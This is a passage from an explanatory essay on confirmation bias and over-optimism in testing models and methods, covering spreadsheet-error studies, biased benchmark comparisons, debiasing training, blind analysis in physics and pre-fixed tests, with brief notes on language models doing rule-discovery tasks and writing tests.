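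The odds rule can be used to measure this overconfidence. A student who sees an 18% chance of error starts with odds of about 4.6 to 1 that the spreadsheet is right. If 86% of such spreadsheets are wrong, the odds should be about 1 to 6. Raising the odds from the second figure to the first would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 28. Pryor's check with a discount rate of zero had a ratio of 4 in the earlier example, so the student is as confident as if the spreadsheet had already passed more than two independent checks of that quality.

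None of this shows that wanting to be right caused the overconfidence. The students earned extra credit for taking part, and Panko did not vary how much they wanted to be right. Someone who builds a model at work and whose promotion depends on it might be even more overconfident, but neither experiment tested that.

### How a comparison comes to favour the new method

Researchers who invent a statistical or machine-learning method usually test it themselves, comparing it with competing methods in the paper that introduces it. They have put months or years into the method, and journals often expect it to outperform the others.

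Suppose a researcher invents a method for predicting which patients will relapse, and it is exactly as good as the standard one. She tries variants of it on a few patient datasets and keeps whatever improves the results. If she then compares the two methods on the same data, hers has the same kind of advantage as the 25-coefficient formula. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012), by Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, describes this as probably the most subtle source of over-optimism in such papers.

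Next she decides which other datasets to include. Her method performs poorly on one of them, and she notices that it has many missing values, so she leaves it out. That is a reasonable ground for excluding it, but she would not have looked for one if her method had performed best.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of disconfirmation bias in how researchers compare their own method with a rival. They know from long practice how to tune their own method, which means choosing its settings, but they leave the rival on its defaults. They also suspect a bug in their code when their own method does badly, but simply record the score when the rival does.

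She also needs a metric for scoring the predictions. The Brier score penalises predicted probabilities that are far from what happened. Another common metric, the area under the curve (AUC), measures only how well a method ranks patients from low to high risk. If her method ranks patients well but gives badly calibrated probabilities, she can justify using the AUC by arguing that ranking is what doctors need. If a method crashes and produces no answer for some of the data, she can choose whether to give it the worst possible score there or the average of its other scores.

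Finally, she has more results than the journal has room for, and prints the clearest ones.

Say she has four datasets and two metrics, which makes eight comparisons. Since the methods are equally good, each comparison has a 50% chance of favouring hers. If the eight were independent, she would have a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of finding at least one that did. Comparisons that share data aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 50%. If she reports only the comparisons that favour her method, she can mislead readers even though every number is accurate.

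### Making an ordinary method win

Several teams have taken these steps on purpose to see how much they affect results. In 2010 Monika Jelizarow and colleagues studied a "promising" method for classifying patients by the activity of their genes, which predicted poorly. According to a talk by Boulesteix, who took part, the team used each of four data sets to find the best of 10 variants of the method and the best of 12 ways of selecting genes, then tried the winning combination on the other three sets. They showed that the method could seem better than its rivals if they searched hard enough, and concluded that inventors should show that a method is better on data they had not used for the search.

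In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a regression method that they didn't expect to have any advantage. It was a variation on the elastic net, which shrinks the influence of less useful inputs. They published their plan before comparing methods on simulated patients. The new method performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net and no better than simple logistic regression.

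Then they changed the simulated data until they found conditions in which the new method beat logistic regression: only a few inputs that mattered, a curved relationship and little data for each input. They dropped the elastic net because comparison with it showed that the new method added nothing. Finally, they reported only the favourable conditions and competing methods, so the invented method looked like an improvement.

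Theresa Ullmann and colleagues (2023) did something similar with a published method for sorting data into clusters. They made the method look better than it was by selecting the data, the settings and the methods they compared it with. They also showed that a researcher can get a better result by trying different random seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random choices. A seed has no scientific meaning, so a researcher can't justify picking one for its results.

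These researchers wanted to produce misleading results, so their success tells us what is possible and not how often it happens. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured the available freedom without inventing anything. They took a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival, based on 18 sets of data, and repeated the analysis in every combination of

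9 choices of data × 2 metrics × 4 ways to handle failures × 4 ways to combine scores = 288

Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one combination, and another four ranked as high as second. The remaining method, which uses no information about individual patients and was included only as a baseline, ranked as high as third. Ten methods could also rank in the bottom two.

Hardly anyone would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl's team also changed one choice at a time and kept whichever option gave a particular method its best rank. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Most needed no more than two changes. The choice of data and metric mattered most and the treatment of failures least.

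Still, one simple method that used only clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations, so the rankings were not arbitrary. A reader who saw all 288 results would learn that this method was a strong choice. Readers can be misled when they see only one result and don't know how the researcher chose it.

### When other people run the comparison

Buchka and colleagues looked for signs of optimistic bias in published comparisons of methods for cleaning up raw data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. They found 19 pairs of methods that researchers had compared at least twice. For each pair, the inventors of the newer method had made the first comparison, and people who had invented neither method had made the others.

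| Who made the comparison | Comparisons in which the newer method did better | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The newer method's inventors | 18 of 19 | 94.7% |
| Researchers who invented neither | 49.5 of 77 (ties count as half) | 64.3% |

When Buchka's team counted each test in the papers separately, the gap was smaller, 83.2% against 61.2%. Inventors admit that their method does worse on some tests, even when they judge it the best overall.

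The newer methods still won more often than not when outsiders compared them, so they were probably better on average. But knowing that a method's inventors reported a win adds very little evidence that it is better. If we treat these shares as probabilities, a newer method starts with a 64.3% chance of winning a comparison by outsiders. Learning that its inventors reported a win would raise that chance to at most 68% (0.643/0.947), and only if every method that would win the outsiders' comparison also won its inventors' one.

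The survey covered one narrow field. The person who extracted the results knew which papers came from inventors and expected those papers to be optimistic, which Buchka and colleagues acknowledge might have affected how he read unclear graphs. They also couldn't calculate the uncertainty in their percentages, because many comparisons involved the same methods or came from the same papers.

The gap of 30 points may not reflect wishful thinking, because selective publication could produce a larger one even if every team were honest. If 100 teams each invented a method exactly as good as the old one and ran a single fair test, about 50 would win by luck. If journals published only those 50 results, inventors would have won 100% of published comparisons, but outsiders who later tested the same methods would find that they win about 50%, a gap of 50 points.

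In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of recent methods, each pair designed for the same task, and tested each method with the data, competing methods and metrics that the other's inventors had used. Three of the four methods performed worse than in their original evaluations.

SFMEB, a method for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than another, had ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its inventors' design. In the design of its counterpart, MBCdeg, it ranked last in 17 of 24 settings. MBCdeg ranked last in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. The fourth method, NEMO, still performed well. Its inventors had reused the design of an earlier comparison, which gave them less room to tailor the design to their method.

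Changing the data made the most difference, even for NEMO and its counterpart PINSPlus, whose teams had both used cancer data from the same source. The teams had chosen different numbers of cancers and prepared the data differently.

The loss of performance has several possible causes apart from bias. Nießl's team were not experts in any of the four methods, and the inventors of PINSPlus might have prepared the new data in a way that suited their method better. SFMEB's special strength is that it doesn't require the user to adjust the data for differences between samples. Its inventors had included settings where that adjustment tends to go wrong, while MBCdeg's inventors had not. It is sensible to choose data that show what a method is for, as long as the inventors don't claim the method is better everywhere.

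A mistake in the original evaluation of SFMEB is some evidence against wishful thinking. SFMEB's inventors miscalculated the AUC in a way that raised some of their rivals' scores but not their own. After Nießl's team corrected the mistake, SFMEB beat its rivals more clearly in the inventors' design than the inventors had reported. If the inventors had checked every disappointing comparison closely enough, they might have found the mistake themselves.

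### Telling a wish from selection and skill

Christina Sauer, who led both the analysis of the 288 combinations and the experiment that swapped designs under the name Nießl, discusses the difficulty in her doctoral thesis, *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (2025). She defines optimistic bias as a systematic difference between researchers' conclusions and those that neutral researchers would have reached on the same question, in the direction of the first group's hopes or expectations. A reader can apply this definition to a paper without knowing what its authors were thinking, but finding the bias doesn't show that their hopes caused it.

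Sauer quotes a 2023 draft in which the inventors of MBCdeg explained that they had claimed high performance for it because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". They removed this statement from the published version. It is direct evidence that they felt pressure to present their method favourably, which is different from believing in it too strongly.

Otherwise, wishful thinking is only one possible explanation. Boulesteix and Strobl's shuffled diagnoses show that selection can make results look better than they are even when nobody hopes for a particular outcome, and the 288 rankings show how many results there are to choose from. The inventors' 94.7% could come from hope, selective publication or skill.

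Sauer explains why asking outsiders to repeat a comparison won't separate researchers' optimism about a method from their skill in using it. The outsiders would have to be neutral and know each method as well as the original researchers did. But people who know a method well usually like it, and people with no attachment to it have usually spent less time learning to use it. If a method does worse when these neutral outsiders use it, the reason could be their neutrality or their inexperience. The original paper may also be too vague about where the method should work for anyone to tell whether the outsiders have tested the same claim.

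Researchers could get around part of this problem by training analysts to use two equally good methods equally well, then randomly choosing which method would earn each analyst a bonus if it won a comparison. Each analyst would choose the data, tuning and metric for the comparison. If the analysts' results favoured whichever method would earn them the bonus, skill could not explain the difference, because the bonuses were assigned at random.

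## Changing the tester: warnings, instructions and training

Panko's students were overconfident mainly because they didn't know how often people make mistakes in spreadsheets. The easiest remedy is to tell them, which Panko tried in a second experiment.

### Telling builders how often others fail

Panko had 55 students each build two spreadsheets, an income statement that included a capital purchase and a simpler bid for building a wall. Before they began, 28 of them read a warning in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors in the first task and 40% in the second. The other 27 read the same tasks without the warning.

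| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected chance of error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Average expected chance of error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Income statements with errors | 85% | 68% |
| Wall bids with errors | 52% | 46% |
| Students who got both right | 7% | 25% |

The warned students were less confident and did better. Seven of the 28 got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 unwarned students. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes a warning could not make people do worse. In a two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

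The warning also brought students' expectations closer to their actual error rate. After building their spreadsheets, the unwarned students expected a 31% chance of error on average, but about 69% of their spreadsheets were wrong. The warned students expected a 43% chance, and 57% of theirs were wrong, so the gap was about 14 percentage points instead of 38. About half of that improvement came from expecting more errors and half from making fewer.

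But the warning's effect wore off on the easier task. Before building the wall bid, warned students put their chance of error at 53%, and unwarned students put theirs at 34%. Afterwards, the warned students' estimate was 34% and the unwarned students' was 31%. Panko suspects that people grow more confident as they find and fix mistakes. If so, a warning given at the start may have faded by the time a builder decides whether to test, and repeating it then might do more good.

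This experiment is unusually relevant because the students were working on their own models. It shows that a warning may help people build more carefully, but Panko didn't measure whether it made them test more afterwards. He thought detailed feedback on each person's own errors, over a series of spreadsheets, would work better than a single statistic about other people. In earlier research he cites, such feedback reduced overconfidence about quiz-like questions.

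### Knowing about bias

A manager could also warn testers about these biases, though many already know about them. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm surveyed 60 software practitioners for *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*. They found that 87% agreed that preconceptions and biases are a cause for concern in testing, and 70% agreed that such biases influence their own judgement. The researchers conclude that testers see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

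That conclusion is plausible, but the two questions are a poor test of it. Someone can worry about a few biased colleagues and correctly believe that they aren't biased themselves. A better survey would ask people to rate themselves and an average colleague on the same bias. Also, 70% admitted to being influenced, which people who refuse to see a problem in themselves would not do.

Admitting to the bias may not change much. Enoiu and colleagues gave bias training to 12 people who had or were working towards doctorates in fields related to software engineering. One group heard a presentation, and the other also practised on a version of Wason's number puzzle. Each group then played a dice game in which they had to work out how the instructor turned each roll into a number. Both groups stuck to their first ideas and chose rolls they expected to support those ideas. The researchers call the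 comparison inconclusive. There was no untrained group, and the members of each group worked together, so the study compared only two cases.

### Instructions to prove oneself wrong

People who run too many tests that they expect their hypothesis to pass could be told to try to prove it wrong. Ryan Tweney and colleagues tried this in 1980 with people doing Wason's puzzle. According to Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, in *When Falsification Fails*, participants proposed more sets that contradicted their hypothesis but solved the puzzle no more often. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses at once didn't help either.

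Advice to falsify a hypothesis doesn't specify which negative test to run. One of Wason's students ran a negative test when she tried 12, 9, 8, but it taught her very little. To think of a more useful one, such as 2, 4, 7, she needed some idea of what else the rule might be, which an instruction to falsify doesn't provide.

In more complicated tasks the advice can do harm. Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1978) used a new version of their particle-firing task, in which people had to discover the laws of motion in a simulated universe of nine screens and 27 objects. They taught half of the participants at length about the value of falsification, but most people still ran tests they expected to confirm their ideas. The few who readily dropped a hypothesis when evidence went against it ended further from the laws than they began.

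Garavan and colleagues later built a larger universe with 55 objects, most of them surrounded by invisible circular force fields that deflected particles. They randomly assigned twenty science students to two groups of ten, telling one group to think of several hypotheses and try to falsify them, and giving the other general instructions on testing. Each student then experimented for two hours.

The students told to falsify did worse on every measure. Their written accounts of the laws earned 3.35 points out of 25 on average, compared with 9.25 for the others. When they judged whether 15 drawings showed a particle's correct path, and corrected the wrong ones, they got 6.5 right, compared with 9.85. The ten students told to falsify made eight correct discoveries of individual laws between them, compared with 27 for the other ten. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04),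 although 20 people is a small sample. The instructions also combined two pieces of advice, so we can't tell whether trying to falsify hypotheses or considering several at once lowered the students' scores.

The students said afterwards that they had mostly followed the instructions, so disobedience is an unlikely explanation. Garavan and colleagues suggest three others, based on watching the students. Designing a test to refute an idea may be harder than designing a test of it. Some students seemed to treat refuting hypotheses as the goal and forgot that they were supposed to be explaining the universe. And some gave up good ideas too quickly.

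One student correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. He tried to disprove this by firing a particle through the rectangle from a point inside its force field. Force fields in this universe don't affect particles that start inside them, so the test could not reveal the field. After two more shots, one of them through a grey object that had no field, he dropped the idea. His hypothesis was right but incomplete, and he treated a failed prediction as a refutation of all of it. Lakatos defended protecting young theories from this kind of premature rejection.

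Tweney concluded from the earlier work that people should look for confirmation while they know little about a problem and try to falsify their hypotheses later. Garavan and colleagues tried to test this by giving half the students a large map with the results of 25 experiments, which should have put them at a later stage. The map made no difference, apparently because the students ignored it and trusted only their own experiments, so Tweney's idea is plausible but unproven.

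Kevin Dunbar's 1993 experiment on gene control suggests that how people respond to an unexpected result matters more than whether they were looking for one. He led 20 participants to expect that one gene switches another on, when the real mechanism was inhibition. Thirteen still believed in activation at the end. Participants first saw results that didn't fit in tests they ran to confirm activation. Those who discovered inhibition had made explaining these results their new goal, while the others stretched their first idea to cover them.

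Unlike someone exploring an unknown universe, a builder with a finished spreadsheet already has formulas that give definite predictions, and can repair one that fails without abandoning the rest. These experiments are therefore weak grounds for telling builders not to try to break their models. They apply better to debugging, when a program has failed and the programmer doesn't yet have a good explanation.

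### Two rules instead of one

Tweney's team had much more success when they changed the task instead of asking people to falsify their hypotheses. In their fourth experiment, the experimenter called every increasing set of numbers a "DAX" and every other set a "MED", instead of saying whether each set fitted the rule. Participants had to discover both rules. Sixty percent got the DAX rule right at their first announcement, compared with six of the 29 students (21%) in Wason's original study.

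Those two figures come from different experiments, but Michael Gorman and colleagues found a similar result in a direct comparison in 1987. They used a harder rule, which 88% of people solved with the DAX and MED labels and 21% solved without them.

Participants in Tweney's two-rule version ran fewer negative tests than those he had told to disconfirm. Suppose a student thinks that DAX means "up by two" and MED means "uneven steps". To check her idea about MED, she tries 2, 4, 7, expecting to hear "MED", but the experimenter says "DAX", which refutes both ideas. She ran a positive test of her MED hypothesis, the kind people find natural. It was also a negative test of her DAX hypothesis, the kind Wason's students rarely tried, and she ran it without having to try to prove herself wrong.

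The labels also make failures more interesting. A set that doesn't fit, which was only a miss in the original puzzle, is now an example of something the participant has to explain.

None of these participants had built the thing they were testing, but a builder could try the same approach by describing the failures as well as the successes. The insurer with the fraud model could write down what an honest claim looks like and check some claims that match. This finds fewer errors overall when the property is rare. With the earlier figures, investigating 100 flagged claims exposes 45 errors, while investigating 50 flagged and 50 unflagged claims exposes only about 25. Two or three of those 25 would be missed frauds, however, which the first plan can't find. The reframing helps most when the first idea is too narrow, as it was in the puzzle.

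### The same remedies for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues tried the two-rule version on language models. They also tried a prompt called "think in opposites", which instructs the model to pick one property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. After three odd numbers, for instance, the model might try even ones.

They report that these prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match only the six runs in which the models reasoned in writing before answering, averaged over the two prompts. The other five runs had different results.

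| Instructions | Average success, six runs with reasoning | Average success, five runs without |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Two rules | 57% | 13% |

The two-rule prompt helped every model that reasoned first but worsened the average performance of those that didn't. Perhaps keeping track of two rules is too much for a model that doesn't reason first, just as Garavan's students may have had too much to think about.

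In the runs with reasoning, the two-rule prompt also raised the average ratio of negative to positive tests from 0.30 to 0.65. This looks like the opposite of the result with people, but the counting method may explain part of the difference. Jhaveri's team counted a set as negative whenever it contradicted the model's guess at the DAX rule, even if the model was using it as a positive test of its guess at the MED rule.

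They then trained two of the Qwen3 models on answers the same models had given under the think-in-opposites prompt. Afterwards, the models did about as well on the number game without the prompt as they had with it. They also improved somewhat on a different game, where they had to find out which objects switched on a machine.

The researchers also gave these models hard mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. After the training, the smaller model eventually solved 60% of one set, up from 33%, and 40% of another, up from 30%. The larger model improved by only a few percentage points, which could have been luck.

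This is closer to correcting one's own work, but a builder rarely has someone to say the answer is wrong. Konstantinou's models had no such help, and checking their own tests didn't make up for having seen the faulty code. The trained models were also compared only with the untrained originals, so another kind of extra training might have helped as much.

### Considering the opposite

People who read results unfairly may need a different instruction from people who choose poor tests. In one experiment in *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people assess studies on a controversial social issue. They asked some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. A second experiment applied the same idea to how people test their impressions of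 someone's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair.

The likely reason is that most people already believe they are being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific comparison to make. If the builder who accepted 991 in the investment appraisal had asked what he would have checked after seeing 300, he would probably have gone through the costs one by one and might have noticed that maintenance was missing. The question helps only if he then makes those checks.

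A similar exercise can reduce the influence of an expected figure. Psychologists call this influence anchoring, because people's estimates tend to stay near the first number they consider. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by a suggested value after they had listed arguments against it. But someone else had supplied that value, and builders may find it harder to argue against a figure they worked out themselves.

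### Training with a game

Training might make such habits last without a reminder. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared an hour-long detective game with a half-hour video. Players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions designed to reveal their biases. After each level, the game explained the biases, showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems. The video explained the same biases with examples but offered no practice or feedback.

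The researchers recruited volunteers in Pittsburgh, and 243 of them completed the first session. They measured confirmation bias before training, immediately afterwards and eight weeks later, when 196 people took the last test. The table gives the improvement since the first test as an effect size, in standard deviations.

| Training | Improvement immediately | Improvement after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
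| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The game therefore had a large effect, which roughly halved in two months. Players also improved on kinds of confirmation bias that the game hadn't taught. But everyone received some training, so part of the improvement in both groups could have come from having taken a similar test before. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

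On a separate test of recognising biases and telling them apart, people who had just watched the video scored 69 out of 100 and those who had just played the game scored 59. The video viewers knew more about bias but remained more biased than the game players. This fits the experience of Enoiu's trained participants and suggests that practice and feedback reduce bias more than learning definitions does.

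### A test in a business school

People may not use such training when nothing reminds them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* by offering the game to students at the business school HEC Paris. In a class that seemed unrelated to the training, the students worked on a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which a racing team had to decide whether to run a car whose engine might fail. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures at which they hadn't. Students had to compare the two to see that failure was almost certain in that day's cold.

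Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The training seems to have kept about one student in seven from making the wrong choice, though most trained students still made it.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described this as a 29% reduction. Its current abstract gives 19%, which matches the data, since 13.4 points is 19% of 72.2.

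In Sellier and colleagues' study, each student's group depended on which training session they had signed up for, not on random assignment, and more careful students might have chosen earlier sessions. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the difference in choices remained after the researchers adjusted for that score and for grades. The difference was also at least as large among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case, who were presumably more alike.

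Why the training worked is less clear. The trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive clue. If the game had taught them to look for contrary evidence, we might expect them to have found more of it. Perhaps it only made them more cautious. The researchers argue against this because differences in confidence didn't explain the result, but a person can be confident in a cautious decision. A second case, in which withdrawing was the tempting mistake, would have helped to show which explanation is right.

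The effect may also fade. Among students who had played the game at least 43 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That isn't significantly different from the 56.8% of more recent players, but the earlier group had only 57 students. In a 2021 review of research on whether the effects of training last and carry over to new tasks, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found only about a dozen suitable studies, nearly all of them about whether the effects last. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

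### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to get analysts to consider alternatives by using a written method. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, analysts list several explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

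Trials of the method have been discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. It may also have made their judgements less consistent. Mandel and colleagues (2018) found that analysts who didn't use the method were slightly more accurate than those who did.

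Anna's case shows one weakness of the method. Low totals from Leeds and Hull are each consistent with both a careless shop and a faulty program. A table of consistent and inconsistent evidence would therefore show nothing against either explanation, even though each low total is ten times as probable if the program is at fault. Analysts who mark only consistency discard the likelihood ratio, the information they most need. The table would still have helped Anna somewhat, because she would have had to write "faulty program" as a column heading.

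### Testing one's own idea

Apart from Panko's students, hardly anyone in these experiments worked on a model of their own. People solving number puzzles tested their own guesses, but they had made those guesses only minutes earlier and lost nothing by dropping them. The business students advised an imaginary racing team, and the intelligence analysts judged evidence that researchers had given them.

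How people test an idea probably depends on whose it is. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, Farris and Revlin (1989) found that students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses they only had to assess, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses. A remedy that works when people test someone else's hypothesis may therefore help a builder less, since the builder came up with the model and has spent weeks on it.

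The more time and effort a remedy takes, the more evidence we should ask for. Panko's small experiment is reason enough to add a line at the top of a spreadsheet template saying that most people make a mistake in this kind of task, because adding it takes almost no effort. Asking what one would have checked if the result had been unwelcome takes a minute. A 90-minute game for every analyst is harder to justify until someone shows that its players find more mistakes in their own models.

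## Changing the procedure: blinding, fixed tests and independent testers

The builder in the investment appraisal expected a result of about 1,000, so he stopped looking for mistakes when his spreadsheet showed 991. Training would have taught him to distrust that match. Another approach is to arrange the work so that he can't see whether the result matches his expectation.

### Hiding the answer

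In a blind analysis, analysts look for mistakes before they see the result. Physicists often do this with a hidden offset. A computer picks a random number, adds it to the result every time the analysis runs, and hides it until the analysts finish their checks.

Suppose the computer had picked 1,870 for the investment appraisal.

| State of the spreadsheet | True net present value | Figure the builder sees |
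|---|---|---|
| As first built | 632 | 2,502 |
| Typing corrected | 991 | 2,861 |
| Maintenance included as well | 592 | 2,462 |

The builder can still see what each correction does, because the differences between the figures are real. But he can't tell that 2,861 means 991, so the number gives him no reason to stop. He needs another rule for stopping, such as checking every cost against the contracts, which would reveal the maintenance. Without that check, he would remove the offset at 991 and be as wrong as before.

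He would still notice a very large error. If he had typed 12,500 instead of 1,250, he would see about 47,800, far more than an offset of a few thousand could explain. The harder problem is that this spreadsheet is small enough for him to work out the answer in his head from the inputs. Physicists at the BABAR particle experiment had a similar problem because they could read the answer off one of their graphs, so they flipped one of its two curves and shifted both by a hidden amount.

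Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, trace the hidden offset to the KTeV experiment. Its physicists wanted to measure ε′/ε, a number that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, to within one or two ten-thousandths. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about it. The KTeV program displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where C was a random constant from a bell curve with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths. The random sign kept the physicists from knowing whether a correction had raised or lowered the true value. They had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their errors, but they removed the rest of the disguise only a week before announcing the result.

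Frank Dunnington used a simpler method when he measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1932. The calculation required an angle in his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees but not exactly, and did not learn the true angle until the end. Physicists testing the law of gravity at Irvine in 1985 had someone outside the team withhold the exact mass of one of their weights. They wanted to prevent what they called a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right. This slackening is an example of Grossman's expectation bias.

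### What blinding protects and what it costs

Blinding also keeps the result from influencing the choices analysts make during the analysis. Physicists discard some of their data to reduce background noise, and they can often set the threshold for discarding it anywhere within a wide range without making the experiment less sensitive. An analyst who can see the result may prefer the thresholds that improve it.

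Klein and Roodman calculate what happens when an analyst applies ten thresholds to 2,500 background events, each of which should keep 90% of them. If each threshold keeps just 1% more events than it should in the region of interest, the apparent signal, in standard deviations, is

(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1

Many people would take a signal of that size seriously, even though it isn't real. Klein and Roodman add that an analyst would have to work hard, or be unlucky with the data, to reach a bias of 1% at every step.

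The usual objections to blinding are that it slows the work and that people may miss something unexpected in data they aren't allowed to examine. Klein and Roodman take the second objection seriously and quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had put the decay's rate below about one in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing background noise. Another laboratory then found the decay at about one in ten thousand, and the physicist saw that his own data had contained the signal from the first day. A team can avoid this danger by hiding only the final number instead of the region where a signal might appear.

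Blinding doesn't correct a bad instrument or a false assumption, such as Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. Analysts who use it may still make changes after they see the result. If they notice an obvious mistake at that point, Klein and Roodman advise them to correct it and report that they made the correction after unblinding.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter (2015) want other sciences to adopt blinding. They argue that it helps analysts consider the opposite of what they expect, since the hidden result might be either. They acknowledge that scientists might resist, because someone has to disguise the data without destroying the features the analyst needs, and this extra work may lead to fewer exciting results. They say that researchers still need to measure blinding's effectiveness, and its popularity in physics doesn't show how well it works.

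### A false signal in the gravitational-wave data

Scientists searching for something nobody has ever detected have no known answer to check their methods against. The teams behind LIGO and Virgo, detectors in the United States and Italy that search for gravitational waves, created one by letting a few members secretly add false signals to the data or leave it unchanged. Those members put the answer in a sealed envelope.

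On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong signal that looked like two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. The researchers all knew it might be false but agreed to treat it as real. According to LIGO, they calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was false.

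The analysts had described a pair of black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the description in the envelope was of a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. Within hours, the teams traced both discrepancies to bugs in the software that had produced the false signal. The software used an outdated model of the wave and had a wrong sign at one detector. The analysts had read the data well, and the test was at fault, as Pryor warns can happen.

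The exercise is good evidence that the teams could recognise a strong signal, but it was only one trial, and teams able to find just half of such signals would have had an even chance of passing. It also gives little evidence of how often they would mistake noise for a discovery. The argument over what to accept may have been a more lasting benefit. LIGO (2017) reports in a set of slides that the collaboration had agreed on its standards for a detection for the first time. It therefore had them when a real signal arrived in September 2015, during a period in which nobody was secretly injecting false ones.

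Model builders can plant errors in the same way. The UK energy department trains analysts on a sabotaged model, according to the Government Analysis Function. Suppose a colleague puts eight errors into a copy of a spreadsheet, and a reviewer finds six of them along with three genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 75% of the genuine ones, so roughly one remains. This estimate of the remaining errors will be too low if the colleague plants obvious errors, which are the easiest to think of.

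### Tests fixed in advance

A builder who chooses tests after seeing the model's output can choose ones the model will pass. Fixing the tests beforehand prevents this, but the builder still has to know the right answers.

Pryor gets around this by picking inputs that make the answer obvious. For example, she sets the discount rate to zero, or sets wage inflation to zero so that the wage bill must equal the monthly rate times the number of months. She also tests invariants, conditions that should hold whatever the inputs, such as percentages adding up to 100. A spreadsheet can check these every time it recalculates.

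A third kind of test isolates one input. Suppose a spreadsheet multiplies a column of quantities by a column of prices and adds up the results. The tester sets the third quantity to 1 and all the others to zero. The total should equal the third price, and if it equals the fourth, the columns are misaligned. To test a formula that looks up values in a table, Pryor fills the table with numbers that show their own position, such as 23 in the second row and third column.

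Panko doubts that spreadsheet developers should rely on running tests, because they seldom have known correct results to compare a complex spreadsheet against, and even professional testers need weeks of training to choose inputs well. He recommends inspecting every formula instead. Pryor's tests partly address his first objection, because they don't require an independent calculation of the whole spreadsheet. But they don't detect missing items. The investment appraisal that omits maintenance still passes the test at a discount rate of zero. The tester expects 5 × 1,250 − 4,000 = 2,250 and gets it, having used the same incomplete list of costs as the builder.

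Pryor finds setting up a full range of tests very time-consuming, so she starts with a few important calculations and adds a test whenever she finds an error. Colver, in *Self-Checks In Spreadsheets*, insists on adding the test before repairing the fault. The builder then sees the test fail on a spreadsheet known to be wrong, which is good reason to trust a later pass.

Fixed tests can still check the wrong things. Colver examined 11 financial models for large projects and found that the most common tests only checked whether the results suited the participants. In models from banks, project promoters and the largest accounting firms, these tests outnumbered checks of the model's logic by about 70 to 30. Models from the banks and large accounting firms had only one formula checking the logic for every 200 to 250 that calculated something. Colver's own company builds and audits such models,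 and one of its models came out best in his survey, but his distinction between the two kinds of test is still useful. When a model fails a test of whether its results suit the participants, the builder fixes the failure by changing the inputs until the results are acceptable.

Programmers sometimes write tests before the code, which prevents them from copying the code's answers into the tests. The AI models in Konstantinou's experiment found more faults when they wrote tests without seeing the faulty code. Sion and April started from correct code and compared four kinds of tester.

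| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The AI agent that built the service | 85.1% |
| A fresh agent that saw only the specification | 90.6% |
| A fresh agent that also saw the code | 93.7% |
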